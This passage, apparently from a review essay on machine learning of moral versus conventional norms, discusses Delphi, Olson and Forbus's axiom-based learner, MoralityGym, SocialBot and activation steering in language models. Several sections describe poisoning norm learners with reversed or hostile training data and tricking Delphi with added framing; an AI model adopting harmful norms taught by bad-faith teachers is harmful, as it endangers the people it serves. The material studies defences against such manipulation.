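The agents also need a way to act while they are still unsure which norms hold. They can follow every norm whose probability exceeds some threshold, or they can pick a set of norms at random, in proportion to how likely each set is, and follow it for a while before picking again. Random picking helps them explore, but an agent that is 90% sure of a norm will ignore it about a tenth of the time. That is tolerable if the norm is about apples, but not if it is about patients. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using the threshold when breaking a norm would have serious enough consequences.

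A robot could avoid this loss, unlike the others, by learning how bad a breach of each norm would be, even if it never learned which norms are moral.

### Reasons to offer

When Olson and Forbus asked the learner without axioms to justify its answers, it could cite only its evidence. If a visitor asks why the robot is standing behind the porters, "people here wait their turn" is nearly a complete answer. But if the patient on crutches asks why it didn't push past him, "fourteen people told me not to" leaves out the main reason, which is that pushing could have hurt him.

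Olson and Forbus admit that their earlier program can't judge the norms it learns. They write that "That's just not what we do here" is a weak justification for not harming others.

A robot that knows the reason for a norm can also work out what to do in cases nobody has mentioned. If it knows that it mustn't push the patient because he could fall, it has grounds for not leaving a trolley across his path or spilling water in front of him. If it knew only that people disapprove of pushing, it would have to wait until somebody complained about each of these things, perhaps after an accident.

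### Rules collected from text

To collect far more norms than a few nurses could teach, researchers turned to crowdsourcing and the internet. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues gathered about 104,000 short descriptions of everyday situations. About 60% came from two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they have behaved badly. Just under 30% came from a collection of very short stories, and the remaining 12% or so from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers then wrote about 292,000 "rules of thumb" for these situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

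This collection mixes norms of every kind, but its labels partly distinguish them. The workers assigned each rule to one or more of four categories: morality or ethics, social norms, advice, and descriptions of how things are. They also recorded whether the act was legal and how much pressure people would feel to conform. A learner that used these labels would not learn all norms in exactly the same way. Training a model only on the acts and the verdicts discards these distinctions.

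Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, came close to that. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements, many of them derived from Social Chemistry 101. A user typed in an act and received a short verdict. Ignoring a friend's phone call was rude, and killing a bear was wrong, though killing one to save your child was okay. "Rude" and "wrong" suggest different kinds of norm, but the scoring reduced the verdicts to good, neutral and bad. Members of the public got favourable verdicts on atrocities by adding that these would make everybody happy. Olson and Forbus class both systems as bottom-up and therefore completely vulnerable to hostile training data.

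Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The training data describe what certain people think, but a system that tells its user "it's wrong" makes a moral judgment, whatever its designers intended. Combining many people's verdicts also hides their disagreements and favours the views of the largest group of annotators. Both points apply to the hospital robot, which could learn that 80% of staff object to something without learning whether the objection is sound, or whether the other 20% are the patients' only advocates.

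Delphi's designers have since accepted part of this. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), presents the system as a predictor of the moral judgements of participants in the United States. The paper acknowledges the system's limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and explores hybrids that combine learned judgements with top-down principles, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher John Rawls. By then, general-purpose language models had replaced both projects for answering such questions, and how those models treat moral and conventional wrongs needs to be tested separately.

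### Learning how far a norm reaches

Defenders of uniform learning can reply that some of these losses come from poor record-keeping. Perhaps a single learning procedure could identify which norms hold everywhere. Shaun Nichols, Alisabeth Ayars and their colleagues have argued that human learners do something like this, and do it rationally.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) cites earlier work to explain why people tend to learn rules about acts, such as "don't push anyone", rather than rules about outcomes, such as "see to it that nobody gets pushed". The explanation uses the size principle, which holds that if all the examples fit a narrow rule, they count against a broader one. Suppose the narrow rule forbids 4 kinds of conduct and the broad rule forbids those 4 plus 8 more, including standing by while somebody else pushes. A robot hears about three breaches, all of which fall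 under the narrow rule. If the examples are a random sample of what the true rule forbids, their probability is (1/4)³ under the narrow rule and (1/12)³ under the broad one, so they are 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. The robot can therefore learn that it mustn't push people without concluding that it must stop others from pushing.

Ayars and Nichols applied similar reasoning to universality in *Rational Learners and Metaethics* (2020). They argued that agreement is evidence about whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a group, and their experiments indicated that people use it this way.

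A robot might do the same with a calculation like this one, which uses invented numbers. Suppose each hospital has a 90% chance of adopting a universal standard if there is one, and a 50% chance of forbidding any given act if each hospital sets its own rules. If all ten hospitals forbid pushing patients, the evidence favours a universal standard by (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. If only six of the ten forbid robots to enter the lift first, the evidence favours local rules by about 18 to 1.

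This deals well with the loss of transfer. A robot that reasoned this way would enter the new wing expecting that it mustn't push people there, but still unsure about greetings. With suitable evidence, it could perhaps learn about permission too, by noticing that a manager's say-so changes how people queue but doesn't stop complaints about injuries.

But agreement shows how widely people hold a norm, not why they hold it. Red traffic lights mean "stop" almost everywhere, but they could have meant "go". Many societies accepted slavery for much of history, but their agreement was no evidence that it was right. A robot in the Inverted World would do especially badly, because it would find that everyone agreed about hitting and conclude that hitting was obligatory everywhere. So this defence doesn't solve the problem of bad teachers, and it doesn't provide the robot with a reason it could offer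 the patient on crutches.

### Practice on silly rules

Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) found an unexpected advantage in learning trivial and important rules together. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, they simulated a group of agents that forage for berries and learn by trial and error. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison works slowly, so an agent has trouble connecting its poor health with a berry it ate much earlier.

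In some simulations, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one got a visible mark, and the others earned a reward for punishing marked agents but lost some for punishing unmarked ones. The taboo helped the agents learn to avoid the poison, since punishment follows much sooner than illness. In another version, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. This "silly rule" led the agents to pass up good food, but it further improved the group's overall returns. The extra taboo gave the agents more violations to punish and so more practice at enforcement, and they learned to obey the rules only once others were reliably enforcing them.

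This suggests an answer to part of the problem of rare harms. Hospital staff correct robots about queueing and greeting every day, and a robot could learn from these corrections what disapproval looks and sounds like. Then, when a nurse shouts at it for the first time outside the resuscitation room, it might understand her at once. If it learned serious norms in a separate system, with its own small set of examples, it could lose the benefit of that practice.

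The simulation is less useful for understanding the other losses. The researchers chose which berries were taboo, clearly marked agents that broke a rule, and set the rewards for punishing them. If the researchers had made only the most nutritious berry taboo, the agents could have learned to enforce that rule just as diligently. The agents had no way to work out that one taboo protected their health and the other was pointless, so they couldn't have explained the difference or dropped the silly rule when it stopped being useful.

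### Appropriateness without a divide

Joel Leibo, who also worked on the silly-rules experiment, and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that people usually decide how to behave by asking, mostly without noticing, what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and then completing the familiar pattern, much as a language model completes a text. Norms, in this theory, are patterns that communities maintain by approving of some behaviour and sanctioning other behaviour. The theory doesn't depend on a basic divide between moral norms and conventions, though a community may treat some norms as especially important or call them moral.

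The theory fits the cross-cultural evidence fairly well. If communities draw the line for themselves, we would expect people in Recife and Philadelphia to draw it in different places, as those interviewed by Haidt and colleagues did. The theory also offers an answer to the loss of transfer, because a robot that completes patterns doesn't start from [0, 1] in a new wing. It can treat the new corridor as it treated the old one, unless something there suggests a difference. The robot might also learn whose permission counts for what, if people respond differently to a manager who changes the queue and a manager who tells them to shove somebody.

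A robot could learn reasons in the same way it learns norms. Nurses say "he might fall" about pushing and "we wait our turn" about the lift, so a robot that imitates them well will say the same. This is better than citing fourteen witnesses, but the robot would be repeating the reason people usually give in that situation, and it would repeat a bad reason just as readily.

To account for grave harms, the theory relies on communities generally punishing them more severely. This works for assaults in a crowded corridor, but less well for harms that people don't notice, such as a quiet breach of confidentiality.

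Bad teachers remain the hardest case for the theory. It explains what a community finds appropriate, and people in the Inverted World find hitting appropriate. A robot that perfectly completed the local pattern would hit people there, and the theory gives it no reason to refuse.

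## Can a norm learner be built to treat moral norms differently?

A robot could refuse to hit people in the Inverted World if it had some moral norms that its teachers couldn't change. Olson and Forbus have built a learner of this kind. It kept most of its moral norms when the training data reversed them, and it still adopted nearly all the reversed conventions. But they tested it by asking it questions in logical notation, which is very different from having a robot act in a hospital corridor.

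### Right by luck

Olson (2022) argued in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a program which takes all its norms from data can hold true moral beliefs only by luck. It believes that hitting is wrong because its teachers said so, and it would have believed the opposite if they had taught that instead.

Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), makes the argument more exact with a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever anyone tells him. His friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know that the moon is cheese, because he would have believed his friends even if it weren't. A scientist who tested the moon with her instruments would know, because the instruments would have given a different result if the moon were rock.

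On this account, a true belief is lucky if the same way of forming beliefs would have produced a false one in many similar possible worlds. The moral beliefs of a robot that learns only from people seem to be lucky in this sense. In our world its trainers say that harming people is wrong, but in very similar worlds they are trolling, joking, or so tired that they click the wrong label, and the robot comes to believe that harming people is fine.

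Much of what anyone knows comes from other people, but Olson replies that the argument doesn't apply to all of it, because a robot can check ordinary facts with its own sensors. If a porter says the lift is on the left, the robot can go and look. It can't use its sensors to check that pushing a patient is wrong. It can only appeal to a more basic norm, such as the norm against harming people, and if someone questions that norm, it needs another. For Olson, the chain ends in moral axioms, a small set of principles that the robot doesn't learn from anybody it meets.

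Tracing a norm back to an axiom is what Olson calls the norm grounding problem. In symbols, the robot has to show that

{M} ∪ B ⊢ N

where M is an axiom, B is the robot's background knowledge, N is the norm in question, and ⊢ means that what stands on the left proves what stands on the right. From "harming is impermissible" and "driving drunk harms people", for example, it can prove that driving drunk is impermissible. Nobody can do this for a convention. Olson's belief that one should wear a suit to a meeting rests on what other people think, and it has no first principle to match or miss.

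The argument assumes objective moral truths, as Olson admits. Someone who thinks that people create morality by agreeing on it will reject that premise. But even without it, a hospital could still worry about a robot whose restraint depends on who trained it. The argument is also weaker against a robot with thousands of independent teachers than against a chatbot like Tay.

### A children's interview for machines

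Olson proposed testing for this kind of luck by adapting the moral/conventional task. The tester first trains the program on a normal set of examples, then on a hostile set with the evaluations reversed. The hostile set also includes false exceptions, such as the claim that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. Each of the interviewer's questions then has a counterpart:

| Question to a child | Test of a program |
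|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Ask whether the act is permissible |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Ask again after the hostile training |
| Would it be wrong somewhere else? | Ask about other contexts, including some from neither set |
| Why is it wrong? | Trace the steps by which the program reached its answer |

A program passes if changing the data changes its answers about conventions but not its answers about moral norms. Olson drops the question about how bad the act is because it doesn't measure luck. Olson also lets the program answer "uncertain", because failing to prove an act wrong doesn't prove it acceptable.

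The hostile training is an imperfect substitute for the teacher's permission, because a head teacher who allows pyjamas is using her authority to change a rule, and reversed examples carry no such authority. A program could resist those examples without having learned what a head teacher or a hospital manager is entitled to change.

Olson argues that training a program on carefully chosen examples before releasing it may not be enough to pass the test, because later training could overwrite what it had learned. It is easy to train a machine on millions of bad examples, while putting a human being through that many would take years or lifetimes.

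### From harm to kicking a dog

Olson and Forbus gave their learner five axioms:

1. Hindering someone's freedom is impermissible.
2. Unfairness is impermissible.
3. Hindering access to resources is impermissible.
4. Harming an agent is impermissible.
5. Helping an agent is obligatory.

None of these mentions kicking, so the program needs a way to get from the general to the particular. It uses a principle from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, called inheritance. If an act is obligatory, so is everything that the act entails:

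if x → y, then OBL(x) → OBL(y)

To call an act impermissible is to say that not doing it is obligatory. If kicking somebody entails harming them, then not harming anybody entails not kicking anybody. So an obligation not to harm brings with it an obligation not to kick, and for prohibitions the principle becomes

if x → y, then IMP(y) → IMP(x)

Olson and Forbus add that a prohibition in one context also holds in every more specific context. Their axioms have no context, so they hold everywhere. For a robot with these axioms, the prohibition on pushing people would already apply in a newly opened hospital wing.

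Suppose someone asks the program about kicking a dog. It reaches its answer as follows:

1. It sets up an imaginary scene containing an act of kicking, the dog that the kick harms, and someone who does the kicking.
2. It takes the axiom against harm and checks whether the scene contains everything the axiom mentions, namely an act of harming an agent and someone who takes part in it.
3. Whoever does an act takes part in it, so the kicker qualifies.
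4. According to the program's background knowledge, a dog is a kind of agent, and kicking an agent is a kind of harming an agent.
5. The scene therefore contains harm to an agent, and by inheritance kicking a dog is impermissible.

The background knowledge comes mostly from NextKB, a database of nearly a million facts about everyday things and how they are related.

Inheritance leads to what philosophers call the Good Samaritan paradox. If the robot must fetch help for a patient who has fallen, inheritance seems to imply that a patient must fall, because fetching that help entails that a patient has fallen. Olson and Forbus avoid this by putting the fall in the norm's context, which sets out when the norm applies, and only the fetching in the behaviour it requires.

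The program keeps what Olson and Forbus call knowledge, which it can prove from axioms, separate from what they call belief, which it derives from people's teachings using Dempster's rule. When it judges an act, it looks for knowledge first and uses belief only if it finds none. Its answer on kicking dogs therefore stays the same however many people tell it that kicking dogs is good. If they tell it to queue on the left, it does as they say because no axiom applies.

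The program keeps the teachings it overrides, because they are still good evidence of what the people who gave them think. It could report them correctly to anyone who asked about local opinion.

### Back to the Inverted World

The Inverted World was their version of the hostile training. Across its 109 different cases, an answer was right if it rejected a reversed moral norm or adopted a reversed convention:

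| Cases | Number | Right with axioms | Right without axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, resting on a prohibition | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Moral, resting on an obligation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional | 75 | 74 | 75 |

With axioms, the program therefore kept 28 of its 34 moral judgements, or 82%. It cited the expected axiom for 26 of those 28. In one of the other two, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a loss of freedom, which is a reasonable choice.

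The zeros in the last column were certain from the start. Olson and Forbus ran the normal and the reversed data as separate experiments, so the plain learner's data in the Inverted World included no one who objected to hitting. The more informative results are that the axioms blocked every reversed prohibition and interfered with only one convention.

The obligations failed because they are inherited differently from prohibitions. A prohibition on harm covers every particular way of harming, but an obligation to help carries over only to more general descriptions of the act. Helping is a social act, so the program can infer "you must do something social" from "you must help". It can't infer that you must help this injured man, because you could meet the obligation by helping somebody else. Nothing therefore stopped the program from learning that you shouldn't help someone who is injured.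 Pranksters in the hospital might teach it to leave a patient on the floor, even though they couldn't teach it to knock him down.

Olson and Forbus compare this with Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement about when and how much. They suggest writing narrower obligations, such as donating once a year. Olson adds the example of a duty to help anyone who is unconscious. A few such obligations could be enough for a delivery robot, since "call a nurse if a patient has fallen" covers much of the help it can give. Olson and Forbus also propose that a program could check what would happen if it did nothing. If leaving an unconscious person in the street harms them, the axiom against harm would prohibit it, and the program would not need a separate obligation to help.

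### How much the test shows

When the psychological studies behind the cases disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to agree with their axioms, so the disputed cases couldn't prove the axioms wrong. They also added concepts to the database by hand when an axiom needed one that was missing.

Olson reports in the thesis that the additions were 120 facts and 20 rules. Under one rule, banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. The rule is sensible, but so specific that it may well have been written for a particular case. A fairer test would use cases collected by someone else after the database was finished.

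The input also made the program's task easier. It encoded "You should hit people" as an act that causes damage and marked a person as the one harmed. The program had to connect this description with the axiom, but it didn't have to work out that hitting hurts. A delivery robot that gets a camera image of a man on crutches and a reading from its bumper would have to recognise harm in them before it could apply the axiom. Olson leaves physical robots to future work.

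Bad teachers could exploit this dependence on facts, so the axioms protect the robot's verdicts only as well as its facts are protected. The Inverted World reversed only the evaluations and left the database alone. If the robot also learned facts from the people around it, the pranksters could tell it that pushing doesn't hurt this patient, or that he enjoys it, without having to claim that hurting patients is good. Olson treats the role of facts as a strength, and it partly is. Drunk driving in a video game injures nobody, so a program that knows this can rightly judge it differently from drunk driving on a road. A robot can also sometimes check its facts.

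The program failed to adopt only one convention, talking back to your teacher. It had found a link in the database between talking back and harm, and concluded that it was impermissible whatever the Inverters said. Rude words can hurt a teacher, so this conclusion isn't absurd, but a robot that defined harm a little more broadly would treat every breach of etiquette as a moral wrong.

### The surgeon's knife

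A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, and cutting is a kind of harm. The rule for prohibitions therefore makes the operation impermissible. But the surgeon is also obliged to cure the patient, so the program can use the rule for obligations to derive an obligation to harm the patient.

Olson and Forbus think this contradiction is useful because it reveals a moral dilemma. A program might settle the dilemma by comparing degrees of harm, or people might remove it by improving the world, as they did when they invented anaesthesia. This reply is unconvincing for ordinary surgery. A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix from a willing patient faces no dilemma, because the patient has agreed to the operation and benefits from it. An axiom that mentions only harm doesn't take the patient's consent into account.

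In the thesis, Olson makes the better suggestion that axioms might supply reasons for and against an act instead of final verdicts. The robot would report that cutting the patient counts against the operation, and a person would decide. This would also help with the case of the nurse who holds down a confused patient. But something must then weigh the reasons, and whatever can outweigh the axiom against harm for a surgeon might also outweigh it for a persuasive visitor.

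### Who chooses the axioms?

The axioms come from programmers, who are people like any other teachers. Olson raised this objection in 2022 and compared it to a familiar complaint about divine command theory, the view that acts are right because God commands them. A robot that avoids harm because its programmers told it to seems no better grounded than one that avoids harm because the porters told it to, since the designer has only given some people's word a higher status.

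Olson answers that the axioms should be extremely abstract, so they depend less on one society's outlook. Olson later added that the people who write them should do so behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy. A careful group choosing a few general principles would then get them right in most worlds similar to ours, and the robot's moral beliefs would depend much less on luck. Olson isn't sure this defeats the objection, and says only that it may have "parried" the objector without having "disarmed" them.

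This modest assessment seems right. A short list does have a practical advantage, because a hospital's ethics committee could read five axioms in a minute and argue about each one, which it couldn't do with a million crowdsourced judgements. But agreement on the list can hide disagreement about what its words cover. The program forbids kicking dogs because its database classifies dogs as agents. If the database also classifies cows as agents, and slaughter as harm, the program must by the same reasoning forbid slaughtering cows for the hospital canteen. Whoever classifies cows as agents therefore takes a side in a serious moral dispute, probably without noticing.

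Olson and Forbus say they want their system to reject the Brahmins' moral objection to the chicken dinner in Bhubaneswar, though it could accept the rule against it as a convention. But the objection depends on whether the meal harms the dead man's soul, and whoever wrote the database has settled that question too.

Even the list of axioms is less settled than it looks. The thesis reports the same test with the same scores but lists seven axioms, including bans on lying and on breaking an agreement. In 2022 Olson named several theories as possible starting points, including Moral Foundations Theory, which counts authority and loyalty among the foundations of morality alongside care and fairness. If the designers had taken respect for authority as an axiom, the program's verdict on talking back to a teacher would have counted as a success.

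### A test instead of a list

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) tries to replace a list of forbidden acts with a built-in procedure, Kant's Formula of the Universal Law. Under this formula, a person should act only on a maxim that they could also will everyone to follow, where a maxim has the form "I will do this act for that purpose". Lists of forbidden acts ignore the purpose for which someone acts, and they require designers to foresee every exception. A robot that can't question its axioms also can't take part in an argument about them.

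Philosophers disagree about what it takes to fail Kant's test. Olson adopts a reading defended by Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which an act is permissible if and only if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted in the same way. In Olson's example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to pay her back. The logic replaces the names with variables to produce a universal law:

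∀a₁ [ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) ]

If everyone who wanted travel money made a false promise to somebody, Jan would know not to believe Karli, and Karli's promise wouldn't get her any money. The false promise is therefore impermissible. The program reaches this result without being given a rule that lying is wrong, although it does need a description of how promises work.

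This resembles the universalisation that Levine and colleagues studied, but they compared everybody's total welfare, whereas the only test in Olson's logic is whether the act still works. The difference matters in the hospital. If the robot cuts in front of the porters to get its medication upstairs sooner, its maxim fails, because cutting in saves no time when everyone in a hurry does it. So the procedure can produce a moral objection to breaking a convention, as it should. But if the robot goes past the cleaners in silence to save a few seconds, its maxim seems to pass, because silence would still save time if everybody kept silent. The cleaners would nevertheless have reason to feel slighted.

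Shoving is harder for the test to rule out than murder for money. Olson argues that the test rules out murder for money because, if everyone did it, others would murder the murderer for the same money. But a heavy robot could still shove past a frail patient in a world where everyone shoves, since nobody could easily shove it back. The verdict also depends heavily on how the robot describes its act. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for now, because people can tailor them to get whatever verdict they want. So far, the logic is supported only by formal proofs for three cases from Kant's ethics. These proofs show that the procedure can produce moral verdicts, but not how often the verdicts would be right.

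### Norms in order of rank

A designer could also rank the norms without considering their grounds. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) give each norm a different whole number for its force and order the norms from strongest to weakest in a "morality chain". They score an agent's behaviour so that a small but meaningful improvement on a stronger norm always counts for more than perfect obedience to all the weaker ones.

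They tested this in 98 simulated variations on the trolley problem. In one of them, a runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him and saves the rest. One norm forbids harming anyone with one's own hands and the other forbids deaths in proportion to their number. With the researchers' example settings, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1, which gives these scores:

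| Action | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "fewest deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking reverses the verdict on pushing. When the other norm comes first, three deaths and five also get nearly the same score, so a very bad outcome can still score high.

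The researchers trained agents by several methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the standard switch scenario, an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal scored 0.037, while an agent that moved at random scored 0.297. The goal-seeking agent scored 0.935 when the researchers subtracted a penalty for breaking norms from its reward, and this method came first in all 14 comparisons they report. In one scenario, though, random movement scored 0.955 and beat a method designed for safe learning, probably because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone.

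A hospital could use such a chain to put harm at the top and queueing near the bottom, so that no number of waiting porters could justify knocking a patient over. But Rosen and colleagues chose the norms and their order themselves, and the agents only learned to obey them. A strict order is also too rigid for many ordinary choices. If avoiding even a slight bump always outranks queueing, the robot may block the lift for ten minutes to avoid brushing against someone. The researchers note that their chains can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

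### Permission that changes

The plain learner couldn't tell the manager's new rule for the lift from one more opinion about the old one. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, deal with a similar problem by taking account of the order in which a person says things and how specific they are. Their example is again called Karli, and she keeps changing her mind about her medical information:

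| Karli says | Later she says | What the program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records | You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking | Tell her husband about the prescriptions, and share nothing else |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Don't share my medical records | Share nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Don't tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking | Share the records, but keep the prescriptions from her husband |

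In the last case the order makes no difference, because a narrow prohibition always limits a broader permission. The designer also decides how the program treats acts that nobody has mentioned. It can assume that sensitive acts, such as sharing information, are forbidden unless Karli has permitted them, and that harmless ones, such as sitting down, are permitted unless Karli has forbidden them.

The researchers built these rules into SocialBot, a Microsoft Teams chat program that learns what people like and whom it may tell. They wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues covering every type of conflict between norms, and SocialBot answered correctly in all of them. This shows that the program follows its rules in restricted English, but only for one kind of act, sharing preferences, and only for one person's wishes at a time. SocialBot also treats an obligation as mere permission, so it will never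 seek out Karli's children to tell them anything.

The system contains no moral axioms, so in the corridor example it would accept "you may push the patients" as readily as "you may skip the queue" if the right person said so. But unlike the axioms, it accounts for people's ability to waive some protections. Karli's right to privacy doesn't depend on hospital policy, but she can let her husband hear about her prescriptions, much as a patient can agree to an operation. Olson's thesis describes axioms and an earlier version of these conflict rules in the same software and says the two could work together. A robot that combined them could refuse to let visitors authorise pushing patients while letting patients decide what it tells their families.

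### Four features in place of a label

All these designs make the difference between norms fairly simple, whether as a wall between knowledge and belief or as a place in a ranking. The evidence from different cultures favoured recording four features separately. For the delivery robot, with invented entries, such a record might look like this:

| Norm | Breach | Where it holds | Who can lift it | Ground |
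|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait your turn for the lift | Minor | This hospital | Management | Fair turns |
| Don't push past a patient | Grave | Everywhere | Nobody here | He may fall |
| Don't hold a patient down | Grave | Everywhere | A doctor, to protect the patient | Pain and loss of freedom |
| Keep bedpans out of the canteen | Moderate | Where people find them revolting | The people eating | Disgust |

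Each of the tested systems has some of the four features. Rosen and colleagues record a norm's seriousness as force. Olson and Forbus record where a norm holds, and their program can name the axiom that supports a moral judgement. Olson and colleagues let the person concerned change the norm. None of the systems stores all four features, so there is no result for such a system to compare with the 28 moral judgements that the axioms preserved. The tests used formal proofs, questions to a program, simulated grid worlds and typed conversations, and none used a physical robot.

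Even a record with all four wouldn't protect the robot from bad teachers if it learned every entry from them. People in the Inverted World would report that nobody can lift the obligation to hit. The designer would still have to fix some entries in advance, most obviously that harm always counts heavily against an act. The designer would also have to control who may record an exception, because otherwise six pranksters could create one by claiming that the doctor had approved the act.

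## Do language models separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

Many robot designers now connect the robot to a general-purpose language model, trained on a vast amount of text, instead of writing a list of norms or moral axioms. The robot then relies on the model to judge what is acceptable. A hospital could install such a robot without telling it anything about queueing or shoving. What the robot did at the lift would then depend on whether the model had learned, mostly from text, that jumping a queue and knocking someone over are wrong in different ways.

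People give different reasons for objecting to moral wrongs and to breaches of convention, and a language model could have learned the distinction from those reasons. But people also call both bad, so a model might have learned only that both are bad. Unlike Delphi, these models weren't trained mainly on a collection of moral verdicts, so we can't tell from their training data which they learned.

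*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), an early study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, compared explanations of moral wrongs and breaches of convention by GPT-4, then a leading model, with explanations written by people. The 299 American adults who rated the explanations didn't know at first that a machine had written some of them, and they rated GPT-4's more highly on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. This shows that GPT-4 could write convincing explanations, but the study didn't measure how well it distinguished the two kinds of wrong.

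### Moral directions

Later researchers have looked inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. In one of Meta's smaller Llama models, the list has 4,096 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and check whether sentences about moral wrongs lie in a different part of that space from other sentences.

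*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 models of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half had been trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they collected about 200 one-sentence stories, such as one about a girl who smirks when a stranger drops their phone. As a control, they collected about 200 breaches of convention in the same format, citing Turiel's distinction as the reason.

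They then computed a direction for each foundation at each layer:

1. Give the model the moral stories and record its activations at the end of each one.
2. Do the same with the breaches of convention.
3. Average each set, and subtract the conventional average from the moral one.
4. Divide the result by its own length, so that every direction has length 1.

In symbols, the direction is

v = (m − c) / ‖m − c‖

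where m and c are the two averages. To score a new sentence with activations h, the researchers multiply the matching numbers in v and h and add up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two activations, and that the averages are m = (5, 2) and c = (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence at (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The moral average scores 4.6 and the conventional average −0.4, so the new sentence lies closer to the moral stories.

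Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They found a separation for every foundation in all seven models without further training. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and was largest on average in Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba.

The researchers call the foundations highly separable, which seems too strong. They also measured how often a randomly chosen moral post scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B the average was 66%, so even there about one pair in three was in the wrong order. The researchers had also picked the layer with the widest separation, considering only layers where it ran in the expected direction. In the smaller Llama model, a third of the layers scored the moral posts below the comparison posts before instruction training,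 and 4% did afterward.

It is also unclear whether the comparison posts were about conventions. The researchers call them "Social Norm" posts in some places and non-moral posts in others. If the posts had nothing to do with morality, the figures show that a model can separate talk about morality from other talk, which is much easier than separating a shove from a breach of queueing etiquette.

Moral Foundations Theory also complicates the moral side of the comparison because it counts defiance of authority and tradition as a moral matter, whereas Turiel's school treats a pupil who calls the teacher by her first name as breaking a convention. Authority was the foundation the models typically separated best. That may help a robot recognise situations that involve rank, but it doesn't show that the models distinguish morality from convention as Turiel did.

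Some of the detailed results support this suspicion. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features, to find what made up each direction. Two of the features closest to the care direction in a Llama model responded to descriptions of extreme suffering, as one would hope. But one of those closest to the authority direction responded to job titles such as "assistant professor". A direction that contains such features partly tracks a sentence's topic, whether or not anyone in the sentence does wrong.

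Seriousness may confound this comparison, as it may have confounded Turiel's interviews. The lists of stories were similar in length and emotional tone, but the direction may still partly measure how bad an act is.

### Pushing a model along a direction

A pattern in the activations might have no effect on what a model does. To find out, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while a model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

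h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the foundation and a negative one pushes it away. The researchers limited the push to a fifth of the activations' usual size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score rose and fell roughly in proportion to α. The effects were often modest. Judging by the reported slope, the strongest push would raise the smaller instruction-trained Llama model's score by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Pushes of this size lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked.

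This is good evidence that the directions affect a model's answers. But the questionnaire measured how much weight the model gives to values such as care and loyalty, not whether it treats a rule as binding after somebody in charge withdraws it. A push towards care might make a robot gentler with patients without changing its answer on whether the management can authorise shoving.

The same Llama model responded less than a fifth as strongly to pushes towards authority as to pushes towards care. The researchers suggest that instruction training had partly merged its representations of obedience and social norms. In Turiel's view, this merging could be an improvement, since many rules about deference are conventions.

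### Good deeds and good grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish between different kinds of goodness. Moral goodness differs from grammatical correctness, for example, so a perfectly grammatical sentence can describe a terrible act.

The researchers wrote sentences about 17 acts, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The kidney donation's morality rating fell only from 9.05 with perfect grammar to 8.66 when the sentence was full of mistakes, while its grammar rating fell from 8.88 to −7.00. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the moral and grammatical ratings was only 0.05, so people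 judged morality and grammar almost independently.

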